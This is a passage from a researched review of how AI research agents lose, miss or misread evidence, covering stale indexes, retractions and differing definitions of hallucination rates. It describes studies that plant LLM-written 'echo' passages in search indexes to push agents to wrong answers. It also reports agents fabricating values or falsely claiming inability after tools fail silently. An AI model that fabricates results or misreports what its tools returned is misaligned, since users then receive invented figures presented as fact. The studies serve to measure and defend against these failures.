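The agents in ScholarCatalyst also omitted papers they had found. In one run, a deep-research agent built on o3 found two of the four credited papers in its first search, where they ranked first and fifth. It made 21 more tool calls and left both papers out of its final list.

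These losses varied by agent. The retriever's top 100 contained 70% of all credited papers. The GPT-4.1 agent put 57% of those in its own top 20, or about 40% of the total. The o3 agent put 48% of them in its top 20, or about 34% of the total. The GPT-4.1 agent's searches returned 46% of all credited papers, so it discarded roughly one in eight of those it saw. The o3 agent discarded about a third of those it saw.

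Li and Zhao (2026) tracked this step directly in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*. They gave an agent 540 questions, each with one correct paper, and a tool for searching 3.16 million paper records. One prompt told the agent to search with the full question, and another told it to use short keywords and change them as needed. Here, a paper counts as "opened" if the agent tried to search its text.

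| Outcome | Full question | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96 | 133 |
| Wrong, and the paper never appeared in the results | 333 | 64 |
| Wrong, and the paper appeared but the agent did not open it | 67 | 277 |
| Wrong, although the agent opened the paper | 44 | 66 |

Keywords brought the right paper into the results far more often, but accuracy rose only from 17.8% to 24.6% because the agent often didn't open the paper. Papers far down the list were easy to miss, since a search could return up to 200, but even when the right paper first appeared among the top five, the agent never went on to open it in 47% of cases. Many of these runs ended because the agent reached its limit on turns or text.

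Li and Zhao tried to make the agent read more by requiring it to open a paper after each search before it could search again or answer. The agent ran 27.4% more searches inside papers, but the number of questions on which it opened the correct paper rose only from 191 to 199. Accuracy stayed at 24.6% because most of the extra reading was in the wrong papers.

The search tool itself can also drop supporting passages, and the agent cannot notice this. Many tools retrieve pages, re-rank them and extract a few passages to return. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmatic Search Agents*, traced supporting passages through such a tool on BrowseComp-Plus and found that 42.7% of those that reached the extraction step never reached the agent.

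To test whether leaving out supporting passages affected results, researchers replayed runs up to a point where the tool had returned none of the supporting passages it had. Replacing one returned passage with a supporting passage from the same page raised the success rate by 16.7 percentage points and cut later searching by 64%. When the response already included some support, adding more made no net difference. The researchers proposed letting the agent write short programs that filter and re-read the pages the tool has already retrieved. Across five models, this raised average success on BrowseComp-Plus by 7.6 points.

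### How the losses compound

Suppose a report states that a model's hallucination rate fell between two editions of a benchmark. Supporting that claim takes four documents: the results table and the methods page for each edition. The methods pages show whether the two rates are comparable. If the agent has an 80% chance of finding each document, independently of the others, it has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of finding all four. To find all four 80% of the time, it would need to find each one about 95% of the time.

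In real searches, the chances of finding each document are not independent, because one good query may return all four and one misunderstanding may lose them all. If each document has an 80% chance of being found, the chance of finding all four can be anywhere from 20%, if no two are ever missed together, to 80%, if they are always missed together. An agent that finds only the two results tables can still write the sentence, even if the methods pages would have shown that the comparison is invalid.

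An agent can also miss a document at several stages. When Hsu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, the search results contained 94.7% of the evidence documents. The agent saw excerpts from 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%, losing about a fifth of the remaining documents at each of these two steps. Some of these losses are harmless, since an excerpt can be enough to support a claim.

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, separated retrieval losses from selection losses using an index with nothing missing. Each of 63 recent papers supplied a research question, and the papers it cited, 17.7 on average, served as the targets. The frozen index of 1,062 documents contained every target. If a report failed to cite one, either the search had not returned it or the agent had not selected it. The two losses multiply:

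citation recall = retrieval recall × utilization

Retrieval recall is the share of target papers that the search returns, and utilization is the share of those that the report cites. The agent, a small model running on a laptop, cited about 40% of the target papers. Its searches returned less than half of them, so its utilization must have been above 80%, and retrieval caused most of the loss. But when Chaganti gave the model the target papers directly, it still cited only about 60%. Better retrieval would therefore have helped this model less than its utilization of over 80% suggests, because it cited a smaller share of the papers when it had more of them.

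The reports based on incomplete searches did not look worse. When the model could read 1,500 characters of each source, an automated judge found support for 58% of the cited claims in both conditions. A reader who checked those citations could not have told that one set of reports had missed most of the relevant papers.

Duplicate documents can reduce these losses. If each of the four facts appears in two different documents, and the agent has an independent 80% chance of finding each document, its chance of getting all four facts rises from 41% to 85%. *CORE* (2026) reports this effect on a version of BrowseComp-Plus with a more repetitive document collection. Agents answered correctly more often than their recall would suggest, because they could get the same facts from other documents.

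### How copies push out primary evidence

Duplicates help only if the claim they repeat is true. A hallucination rate from a press release may appear in dozens of news articles and blog posts, while the benchmark table that corrects it appears on a single page. Standard retrievers score each passage separately and don't rank it lower for repeating others, so copies of the wrong rate can fill the results and leave no room for the table.

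*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested this with 1,114 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The index held 21 million passages, each search returned three of them, and the agent could search up to four times. For each question, a language model wrote short passages that stated the same wrong answer in different words, without support. The researchers added one, three or eight of these "echoes" to the index and left the passage with the correct answer in place.

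Across the models tested, eight echoes turned 58–73% of previously correct answers into the planted wrong one. For the three larger Qwen2.5 models and Search-R1, a single echo overturned 29–48%. A larger model did not help. With eight echoes, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 switched to the wrong answer on 63% of these questions, and the 7-billion version on 61%.

The next table shows why. It covers three versions of the 7-billion model and only questions that each version answered correctly without echoes.

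| Version | Runs that retrieved the primary evidence: one echo / eight echoes | Planted answer with eight echoes: evidence retrieved / not retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6% / 20.1% | 30.8% / 69.7% |
| Trained to match reference answers | 72.0% / 31.2% | 33.7% / 81.9% |
| Trained with a penalty for wrong answers | 65.4% / 22.1% | 24.5% / 84.5% |

When the agents had the primary evidence, they gave the planted answer 25–34% of the time with eight echoes, about as often as with one. Without that evidence, they gave the planted answer 70–85% of the time. The extra echoes therefore misled the agents mainly by keeping the primary evidence out of the results.

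Echoes also made agents stop searching sooner. Search-R1 averaged 2.5 searches per question without echoes and 1.9 with eight. Even if a tool never returned the same passage twice, eight echoes could fill the results of the first two searches and most of the third.

The agent may also find evidence more often on easier questions, which could explain part of the difference. Retrieval is more clearly insufficient when no single document states the correct answer. In *DRNOISE* (2026), agents had to work out the answer to each of 100 tasks by combining records such as shipment logs and safety certificates. Adding one document that stated a wrong answer lowered the accuracy of four strong models by 66–88 percentage points. The agents had often retrieved truthful records but accepted the wrong answer without checking it against them.

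Yang and colleagues trained agents to search beyond sources that repeat a claim. The model first learns from example searches that look up the article linking the question to its answer, instead of searching again for the claimed answer. It then undergoes reinforcement learning, with a bonus for retrieving the primary evidence and a reward rule that also covers abstention.

With eight echoes, the trained models switched to the planted answer on 29–31% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model switched on 59%. Across all questions, the share of its runs that retrieved the primary evidence rose from 7.1% to 25.8% after training, and its accuracy rose from 5.5% to 16.7%.

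About three-quarters of the runs still missed the evidence, so part of the improvement came from agents abstaining or giving some other answer. The training also worked less well on echoes from a language model that wasn't used in training. The 7-billion-parameter model switched on 39% of questions with these echoes, compared with 19% when the echoes came from the language model used in training. Removing passages with the same meaning from the search results increased the share of runs in which the trained agent retrieved the primary evidence to 36.2%.

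## Outdated indexes: how a report on hallucination rates goes wrong

A search can also return an outdated version of the right page. The copy in the index may predate a correction, or an old page may rank above the one that replaced it. Either way, the agent gets a real document, and nothing in the text shows that its number has since been corrected or replaced.

### How a stored copy falls behind its source

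Websites usually don't notify a search engine when a page changes, so its crawler has to revisit the page to check. Until it does, the index keeps the old copy. Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how much of the time such a copy is current. They call a copy fresh if it matches the live page and define the freshness of an index as the share of its copies that match.

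Their model assumes that a page changes at random moments, independently of earlier changes, at an average rate c. The chance that it has not changed by time t after a visit is then e^(−ct). Averaging this chance over the interval I between two visits gives the share of the time that the copy is current:

freshness = (1 − e^(−cI)) / (cI)

If a results table changes once a month on average, its stored copy is current 63% of the time with monthly crawls, 32% with quarterly crawls and 8% with yearly ones. To keep the copy current 80% of the time, the crawler would have to visit about every two weeks.

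These figures assume evenly spaced visits. If visits come at random, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + cI), and an average of one visit a month keeps the copy current only half the time. Cho and Garcia-Molina's example of random visits is a system that refreshes a page only when a user requests it.

A crawler can make only so many visits, and giving most of them to the fastest-changing pages can lower the average freshness of its copies. Suppose one page changes nine times a month, another changes once, and the crawler can make ten visits a month. If it visits the first page nine times and the second once, each copy is current 63% of the time. If it visits each page five times, the copy of the first is current 46% of the time and the copy of the second 91%, which raises the average to 69%. A crawler tuned for average freshness may therefore visit fast-changing pages, such as leaderboards of AI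 models, too rarely to keep its copies of them current.

Cho and Garcia-Molina checked their model against data from 270 websites, but a leaderboard probably changes in bursts, when companies release new models, so these percentages are only a rough guide. An agent that opens the live page avoids the stale copy, but the index still determines whether the page appears in the results.

Freshness measures only whether the stored copy matches the page. If a publisher never edits a news story from 2023, the copy stays fresh while the numbers in it become outdated. For questions about AI, where models change every few months, outdated pages are probably a larger problem than outdated copies.

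### Why old pages rank above new ones

An old page has had years to collect links, which web search engines count in its favor. Other sites have also had time to copy it, and the copies can push primary evidence out of the results. Its wording may also be closer to the query. Articles from 2023 discuss how often "chatbots" or "ChatGPT" hallucinate, which is how many users still phrase the question, while a results page from 2026 may list scores on a named benchmark for models the user has never heard of. BM25 and cosine similarity don't take dates into account, so they may rank the older articles higher.

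In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval on facts that had changed. They compared monthly Wikipedia snapshots from 2024 to find sentences whose facts differed, then had a language model write questions that each had a current answer and an outdated one. Their search index held both old and new versions of the articles. With ordinary BM25 ranking, the top five results included a current document for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%.

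The researchers then lowered the scores of older documents. Outdated documents now reached the top five for only 49.5% of questions, but current ones did so for only 70.2%. A date penalty probably also lets recent, irrelevant pages rank above a correct page that is a few months old. Re-ranking the passages with a second model to match meaning better did not solve the problem either. It raised the share of questions with a current passage in the top five from 73.1% to 77.5%, but it also raised the share with an outdated one from 55.1% to 56.8%.

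### What a model does with an outdated passage

Ouyang and colleagues also tested giving the model both current and outdated passages. They gave it the current date, told it to prefer the latest information, and labeled each passage with the date of its last edit. The table compares two sets of three passages. The first set had one current passage and two irrelevant ones, and the second had one current, one outdated and one irrelevant passage.

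| Model | Correct answers: without / with the outdated passage | Wrong answers: without / with the outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% / 81.1% | 4.3% / 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% / 66.9% | 4.9% / 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% / 54.5% | 4.1% / 19.9% |

A single outdated passage more than tripled each model's wrong answers, even though the models were also given the right answer and the dates. Irrelevant passages did much less harm. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 92.6% of the questions correctly when given six of them instead of two.

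No single passage order suited every model. Putting the newest passages first raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 88.4% and lowered Qwen2.5 to 41.4%. When the search returned only outdated evidence, the models gave wrong answers more often than when it returned no relevant evidence.

These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may handle dates better. The outdated passages were also earlier versions of the same articles, so they closely resembled the current passages. Old pages on the open web vary more.

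Commercial assistants made similar errors in 2025. The German broadcaster DW found an assistant naming Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office, and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. These answers could have come from either an outdated page or the model's memory.

### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it posts a notice on its own site, but copies elsewhere may carry no warning. An agent that finds one of these unmarked copies has a complete paper that matches its query well, with the original argument and data unchanged.

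Models can rarely identify retracted papers from training alone, so an agent has to look up a paper's status. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Depending on the model, they wrongly classified 82–88% of the articles as not retracted. In a test on 34,070 other articles, the models made only 28 false claims of retraction.

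Tools that search the literature often don't warn that a paper has been retracted. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer et al., 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited on record. When asked for an overview of a paper's topic or a list of relevant articles, Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of the 15 cases, ChatGPT 5 in 3, and SciSpace, a tool built for research, in 8.

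The test also asked each tool to summarize each paper, say whether it had been retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting everything right for 8 papers, while the three research tools did so for none. The researchers could not establish the cause, but they point out that several of these tools rely on their own databases and don't regularly update them from services that record retractions.

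A tool can also avoid retracted papers by failing to find them. *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025) tested three chatbots with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT relied on retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53, and DeepSeek in one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about, so DeepSeek's result may not reflect any ability to recognize retractions.

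### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Even an up-to-date page can mislead an agent looking for a hallucination rate, because researchers use the term for different quantities. One is the share of references that a model invents. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics typical of student essays. They searched for every reference and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 18% of its 414.

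Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, measured much the same quantity under different conditions. They asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science, then used software to search for works with matching titles. The software found no match for 50.3% of about 332,000 references. The rate ranged from 14.2% for a DeepSeek model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan, and GPT-5 was near the middle at 50.9%. Turning on web search did not consistently lower the rate.

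The models invented 27.6% of the references they dated to 2000 and 98.8% of those they dated to 2025. Xu and colleagues call their results a controlled baseline and warn against reading them as an estimate of how often models invent references in ordinary use.

That warning is justified. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) used questions based on guidelines for orthopedic surgeons and found that ChatGPT-5 invented 7.1% of 2,736 references. GhostCite's rate for GPT-5 was about seven times as high. The studies differed in subject and prompts, and one used the consumer product while the other accessed the model through an outside platform.

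The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination rate" for something else. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and calculates:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures guessing, or how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The questions are also unusually hard. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, its developers selected questions that challenge the leading models, and the models have to answer without search or other tools.

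One set of results can therefore produce several rates. The marketing blog Elite Content Marketer quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 5 on this test as 46.9% correct, 26.5% wrong and 26.6% abstained.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All questions | 26.5% |
| Questions the model attempted | 36% |
| Questions the model did not answer correctly | 50% |

Artificial Analysis uses the last of these. Its rate can be high for a model that rarely gives a wrong answer. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10 has a rate of 100%. A model that gets 30 right, gets 35 wrong and declines to answer 35 has a rate of 50%, even though it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

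Journalists have confused these rates. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which is impossible under that definition because the two add up to more than 100%. Under the testing firm's formula, the model answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. The news site The Decoder correctly explained that the 88% indicates overconfidence, not ignorance.

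Artificial Analysis has since published hallucination rates for newer models. In late October 2026, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. In November, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The firm launched version 1.1 of the test in October 2026, so comparing these rates with Gemini 3 Pro's 88% would mix two versions.

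### A constructed example

Suppose that in December 2026 a user asks a deep-research agent how often language models hallucinate. The agent and its draft sentences below are invented, but the studies and figures are real.

If the agent's index contains little from after 2023, it may find the paper by Walters and Wilder and write, "The most advanced language models invent 18% of the references they provide." The citation leads to a real paper with that number in its abstract. The sentence would have been a loose but fair summary in April 2023, when the researchers ran their test. In December 2026 it is unsupported, because the paper covers no later models. The agent has also replaced "GPT-4" with "the most advanced language models", removing the detail that would have alerted a reader to the figure's age.

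With a more current index, the agent could make a different mistake. It could combine the 2023 paper with the latest figures from Artificial Analysis and write, "Hallucination rates rose from 18% in 2023 to 59% in 2026." From the same sources, it could also write that they fell from 55% to 4%. Both trends are false even though the numbers are real, because the 2023 figures are shares of references and the 2026 figures are shares of the questions that a model did not answer correctly.

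Even with the same definition throughout, "The share of invented references rose from 18% for GPT-4 to 51% for GPT-5" would not be a fair comparison, because the two models had different tasks. GPT-4 chose its own sources for essays on broad topics, about ten per essay, while GPT-5 had to fill lists of a fixed length in assigned fields. If the report used the orthopedic study instead of GhostCite, the share would appear to have fallen to 7%.

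An agent can also pick up such mistakes from its sources. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues checked 176 references that GPT-4o had written for reviews on mental health. The model had invented 35 of them, or 19.9%. Another 64 referred to real works but contained errors, such as a wrong year or a faulty link. Together these are 56% of the references, although the paper's abstract puts the share at "nearly two-thirds". The technology site Tech.co reported the study under the headline "ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time". The article gives the correct breakdown, but an agent that sees only the headline in its search results would come away with a fabrication rate almost three times the actual one.

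### Where "3% to 27%" comes from

The agent might instead write, "Chatbots make up information 3% to 27% of the time." It could cite several pages whose agreement would look like independent confirmation. One, from the industry site Outsource Accelerator, makes nearly the same claim and attributes the figure to tests by Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools.

The same figures, and the same quotation from Vectara's chief executive, appear in a November 2023 New York Times article by Metz, *Chatbots may 'hallucinate' more often than many realise*. Metz explains that Vectara gave chatbots news articles to summarize and checked whether the summaries added anything. In one case, a Google model read a short report about plants that police had found in a warehouse, and its summary valued the plants at £100,000, a figure not in the report.

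Tom's Hardware's *AI Models Ranked By Hallucinations* describes the method in more detail. Vectara gave eleven models more than 800 short documents and told them to summarize each one using only its text. Another model then checked each summary for information that was not in the document. The 3% and 27% figures therefore originate in Vectara's own test, as the rates for the best and worst models of late 2023. OpenAI's models had the lowest rate, and Google's Palm chat had the highest. Meta's models were at about 5%, and Anthropic's Claude 2 was just above 8%.

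The test measured how often a model adds something when the text it needs is already in its input. It did not measure how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong, and Vectara's researchers thought rates might be higher on other tasks. The checking model can also make mistakes, as a Stanford computer scientist pointed out in Metz's article.

Later reports tied the figure less clearly to the test. In February 2024, the news site SiliconANGLE still named Vectara's leaderboard and said that most major models fell between 5% and 10%. In May 2025, its article *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector* said that traditional models hallucinate in "about 3% to 10% of queries on average". That sentence refers to queries, not summaries, and gives no source. The range resembles Vectara's results and the article is about a Vectara product, but the connection is a guess.

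A teaching page called *ai detection* states that ChatGPT's hallucination rate fell from 15–20% to 3% between January and November 2023. The earlier figure comes from a January article about ChatGPT's responses in general, while the later one matches Vectara's result for summaries. If Vectara's result is the source, the apparent improvement comes from comparing two different measurements.

Lists of statistics make this kind of switch easy. SQ Magazine lists hallucination rates of 0.7–1.5% for summarizing documents alongside rates of 58–88% for legal questions, so an agent that retrieves the page can find a rate to fit almost any claim.

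To avoid these errors, the agent would have to open the original source of each number and record what the researchers counted, what they divided it by, which models they tested and when. The answer would then be longer and would not contain an overall rate:

> No single rate describes how often language models hallucinate. In April 2023, GPT-4 invented 18% of the references in a set of short literature reviews, and GPT-3.5 invented 55%. In a study published in 2026, researchers asked 13 newer models for lists of computer science references and found no matching work for 14% to 95% of the references, depending on the model. Artificial Analysis instead measures how often models guess. In November 2026, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort and without search, gave wrong answers to 59% of the hard factual questions it failed to answer correctly.

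## Failed tools and partly loaded pages

An agent can choose the right document and still not receive its contents. The server may not respond, a login page may appear instead of the article, or a database may return only half a table. Whether the agent admits the problem depends largely on whether the tool reported it.

### Announced and silent failures

A tool's response usually has a status and some content. In an announced failure, the status shows that the call failed. Websites use numeric statuses, such as 404 when the page doesn't exist, 403 when the server refuses access, and 500 when the server hits an error. A timeout, when no response arrives within the time limit, is also an announced failure.

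In a silent failure, the status indicates success (200 for a web page), but the content doesn't provide what the agent asked for. The result may be empty, a file may stop partway through, a field may contain only "[REDACTED]", or a login page may load instead of the requested page. The agent has to notice the problem from the content alone, as it does when a search returns only irrelevant passages.

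The software that connects a model to its tools can hide a tool's error from the model. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) audited an agent system's code and listed 76 places where an error could be reported or lost. A tool's error did not reach the model as an error in any of them. The model received an ordinary result or an empty object instead.

### Answers from tools that returned nothing usable

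*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model tells the user after each kind of failure. Each of its 1,024 items asked for an exact value from a fictional internal system, such as a stock count or a patient's latest hemoglobin level. The model had to call a tool, and every call returned the same unusable response, so retrying could not help. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, inexpensive Google model from 2025.

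In the paper's main example, a user asks for a bank balance, and the tool returns the status "ok" with the value "#Zx!!". A second model sorted the responses into four labels:

| Label | What the model does in the bank example |
|---|---|
| Honest report | Declines to give a balance and explains that the service returned an unreadable value |
| Unfaithful refusal | Declines, but falsely claims that it cannot access account balances |
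| Hedged answer | Gives "#Zx!!" as the balance and warns that it may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | States a balance of $4,182.30, or gives "#Zx!!" as the balance without a warning |

Unfaithful refusals and fabrications count as dishonest. The main results cover 688 items and leave out those that asked for something the tool was never meant to provide, since a refusal there could be truthful. These are the rates under the "deployment" prompt, which told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned:

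| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | Success | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | Success | 23.3% |
| Outdated data or an unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | Success | 14.0% |
| An empty result | Success | 8.1% |
| A response that stops before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |

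The average rate of dishonest answers was 14.10% across all eight types and about 19% across the six silent ones. Nearly all the dishonest answers were fabrications, but some may only have repeated a placeholder. A reader would notice a balance of "[REDACTED]" but not an invented one of $4,182.30, so the highest rates probably overstate how often readers would be misled.

Even without the instruction to rely on the tool, 10.17% of answers were dishonest. The rate was 12–25% with the standard prompts of three widely available agent frameworks. Sethi and colleagues also read the prompts of nine such frameworks and found that none included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

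Their fix adds a prompt instruction that requires the model to write a line before answering, stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Failure includes empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. The instruction cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse.

Telling the model to verify the tool's response, without naming a failure state, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. The researchers conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to giving a value. The line also lets other software detect failures easily. More than 99% of the responses that included it were honest, while almost half of those that omitted it were fabrications. The repair was less complete with other prompts. It reduced the dishonest rate from 28.29% to 6.09% with the prompt from CrewAI, one of the three frameworks.

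Every tool call in the test failed, so the results can't show how often the new line would make a model report a failure after a successful retrieval. The labels were assigned by a model from the same family as the one being tested, and the researchers checked them against a person's labels on only 30 responses.

### The sum of half a table

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on longer tasks with real files, databases and a small local web server. The agents were built on two Llama models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers made a tool fail in one of nine ways and left another route to the answer in each task. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents answered correctly 45.6% of the time, fabricated an answer 17.3% of the time, and otherwise reported a failure or gave no result. The table shows five of the nine faults.

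| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |

One task asked for total revenue, which was $48,750. The tool returned only half the rows, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The agent correctly added the numbers the tool returned, but it described half the rows as all of them. To notice the missing rows, it would have needed some independent sign of the table's size, such as a row count.

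A further experiment kept the tool and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Partial data led agents to fabricate most often, in 35.2% of runs, compared with 19.8% for an empty result and 16.0% for a message denying access.

Truncation appears to be most dangerous when the remaining data is enough to compute a plausible answer. For example, a model can still calculate a total from half a revenue table. In the study by Sethi and colleagues, the truncated response stopped before the requested value, so the gap was obvious. This may explain the study's low rate for truncated responses, which seems to conflict with the finding above.

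Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. Retrying could not fix these faults, so the lower rate did not come from recovering the missing data. An agent that retries has noticed a problem and has a reason to report it. When a call returns partial or malformed data, it appears to succeed, and agents retried such calls at most once in 91% of runs. Kaynar and colleagues call this uncritical acceptance of faulty data "silent ingestion".

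Their comparison probably overstates the benefit of retrying, because the 20.7% group includes the partial-data runs, in which agents saw no failure that would prompt a retry. When the tool denied access or required a login, the fabrication rate was 11–15% regardless of how often the agent retried.

A monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% by checking answers against the tools' outputs and checking the agent's steps after an error. When the tools returned partial data, the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with everything the tool returned.

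An instruction never to fabricate lowered the overall fabrication rate to 13.7% but also did not help with partial data. The status line from the other study might fail here too, because an agent that believes it has the whole table would presumably declare the retrieval "OK". Written reasoning gave some protection. When agents acted without reasoning first, fabrication rose to 25.6% overall and to about 52% with partial data.

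### Silent failures in live data services

The faults in these two studies were deliberate, but working services also fail silently. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to live commercial services. One business-contact search service returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" at companies within a certain size range. For "vice_president", it returned zero people and a success status. When they wrote the size range as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 people. An agent could therefore report that no such people exist, or give a total nearly six times too high.

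The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary tasks that used these services. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the models told the user that nothing matched 41% of the time and invented a figure 12% of the time. One model answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies" after the tool returned nothing. In 11 of the 94 runs, the model tried another search term, but this never worked.

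Li and colleagues traced the problem to the services' documentation. When software could read the list of allowed values, all 111 wrong values produced an error. When the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 wrong requests failed silently. Adding one service's accepted values to its machine-readable description reduced silent failures from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the services.

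Scientific databases have similar problems. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 biology and medicine resources that agents can use through the ToolUniverse platform. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases, but they chose cases where the documentation suggested a problem, so this is not an estimate of how often the tools fail. For example, the tool for an archive of electron-microscopy data returned at most 1,000 of the archive's more than 61,000 records per search. The agent usually disclosed explicit errors, such as an unavailable service, but often failed to mention that results might be incomplete.

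The software around the agent could also detect silent failures and report them to the agent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a system that checks every tool result. When a value fails a reliable check, the system withholds it and tells the agent which value it could not verify. When a value fails a less certain check, the system passes it on with a warning. Withholding the value is probably safer, since a low-confidence warning had little effect in the earlier search experiment.

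### Web pages that load without their content

The two fault-injection studies used databases, files and simulated tools, so applying their results to web research is an inference. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) measured directly how often web pages fail silently. In October 2026, Zhang downloaded thousands of pages with a program that doesn't run page scripts. Of the pages that returned status 200, 20.9% lacked their main content. Many of these contained only menus and an empty frame, because a script loads the text. Others were bot checks, block pages or error pages.

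The sample included 4,795 pages that AI systems had cited in answers to experts' questions. About half returned status 200, but 23.2% of those lacked the main content, so roughly 12% of all the cited pages failed silently. Only about 40% loaded with usable content. Most of the bot checks and block pages came from four hosts: Scribd and the scholarly publishers MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer. Zhang labeled the pages automatically, and a closer review of a subset suggests that the true rates may be somewhat lower. The rates also depend on the program and network connection used to fetch the pages.

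Zhang flagged a page as a likely failure if it had fewer than 930 characters of text, redirected to the site's homepage, or closely resembled the site's response to a made-up address. These simple checks caught 86% of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. In a simulation, reopening only the flagged pages in a full browser reduced the share of unusable pages passed to the agent from 25.7% to 7.8%.

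Partial losses are harder to catch, because a long article missing its results table would easily pass a length check. Even when the simple program retrieved a page's main content, it missed more than a tenth of the sentences and numbers on 17.3% of pages.

Zhang measured what pages contain, not what agents write about them. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' behavior by giving 13 models links to pages they could not open because of paywalls, logins, dead links and other barriers. In tasks where no legitimate copy was available, the agent was supposed to say so and identify the barrier. On average, the models did this in 58.0% of these tasks on a simulated web and 61.2% on recordings of real sites. Rates on the simulated web ranged from 19.1% for MiniMax-3.1-Flash to 88.0% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

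Many of these barriers were announced, yet the agents reported them less reliably than Gemini 2.5 Flash reported server errors and timeouts. The scoring was stricter, since an agent could also fail by misidentifying the barrier or breaking a site's access rules. But these agents could also keep searching, and they often took answers from pages with a title or topic similar to the missing page's. An announced failure therefore offers less protection on the open web, where an agent can nearly always find another page. Adding the access rules and a reporting checklist to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's honest-reporting rate from 68.4% to 82.7%.

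### Abstracts in place of full papers

When an agent loads only part of a research paper, that part is probably most often the abstract. *PARNESS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, estimates that an abstract is 30 to 50 times shorter than the paper's body. Some systems read only abstracts because their search interface provides nothing else. Kim and colleagues also showed agents only titles and abstracts in the main ScholarCatalyst test, and they note that abstracts often omit critical details.

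An abstract, like half a revenue table, gives an agent enough to write a plausible sentence. It may state the main result but leave out the sample size, the exceptions or the definition behind a percentage. It may also be wrong. The abstract of the earlier study of GPT-4o's mental-health references overstates the share that were fabricated or faulty, and an agent that read only that abstract would repeat the error and cite a real paper for it.

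Reading only abstracts doesn't always produce worse reports, however. *Affinage* (2026), a system that summarizes what genes do, normally reads only abstracts. When its developers tried using full papers, they could retrieve only about 46% of those cited. The full texts yielded 16.2% more findings, but an automated judge rated the resulting summaries about equal to those based on abstracts. The evaluation marks claims as unsupported if they go beyond the text Affinage read, so the main drawback of using abstracts was missing information.

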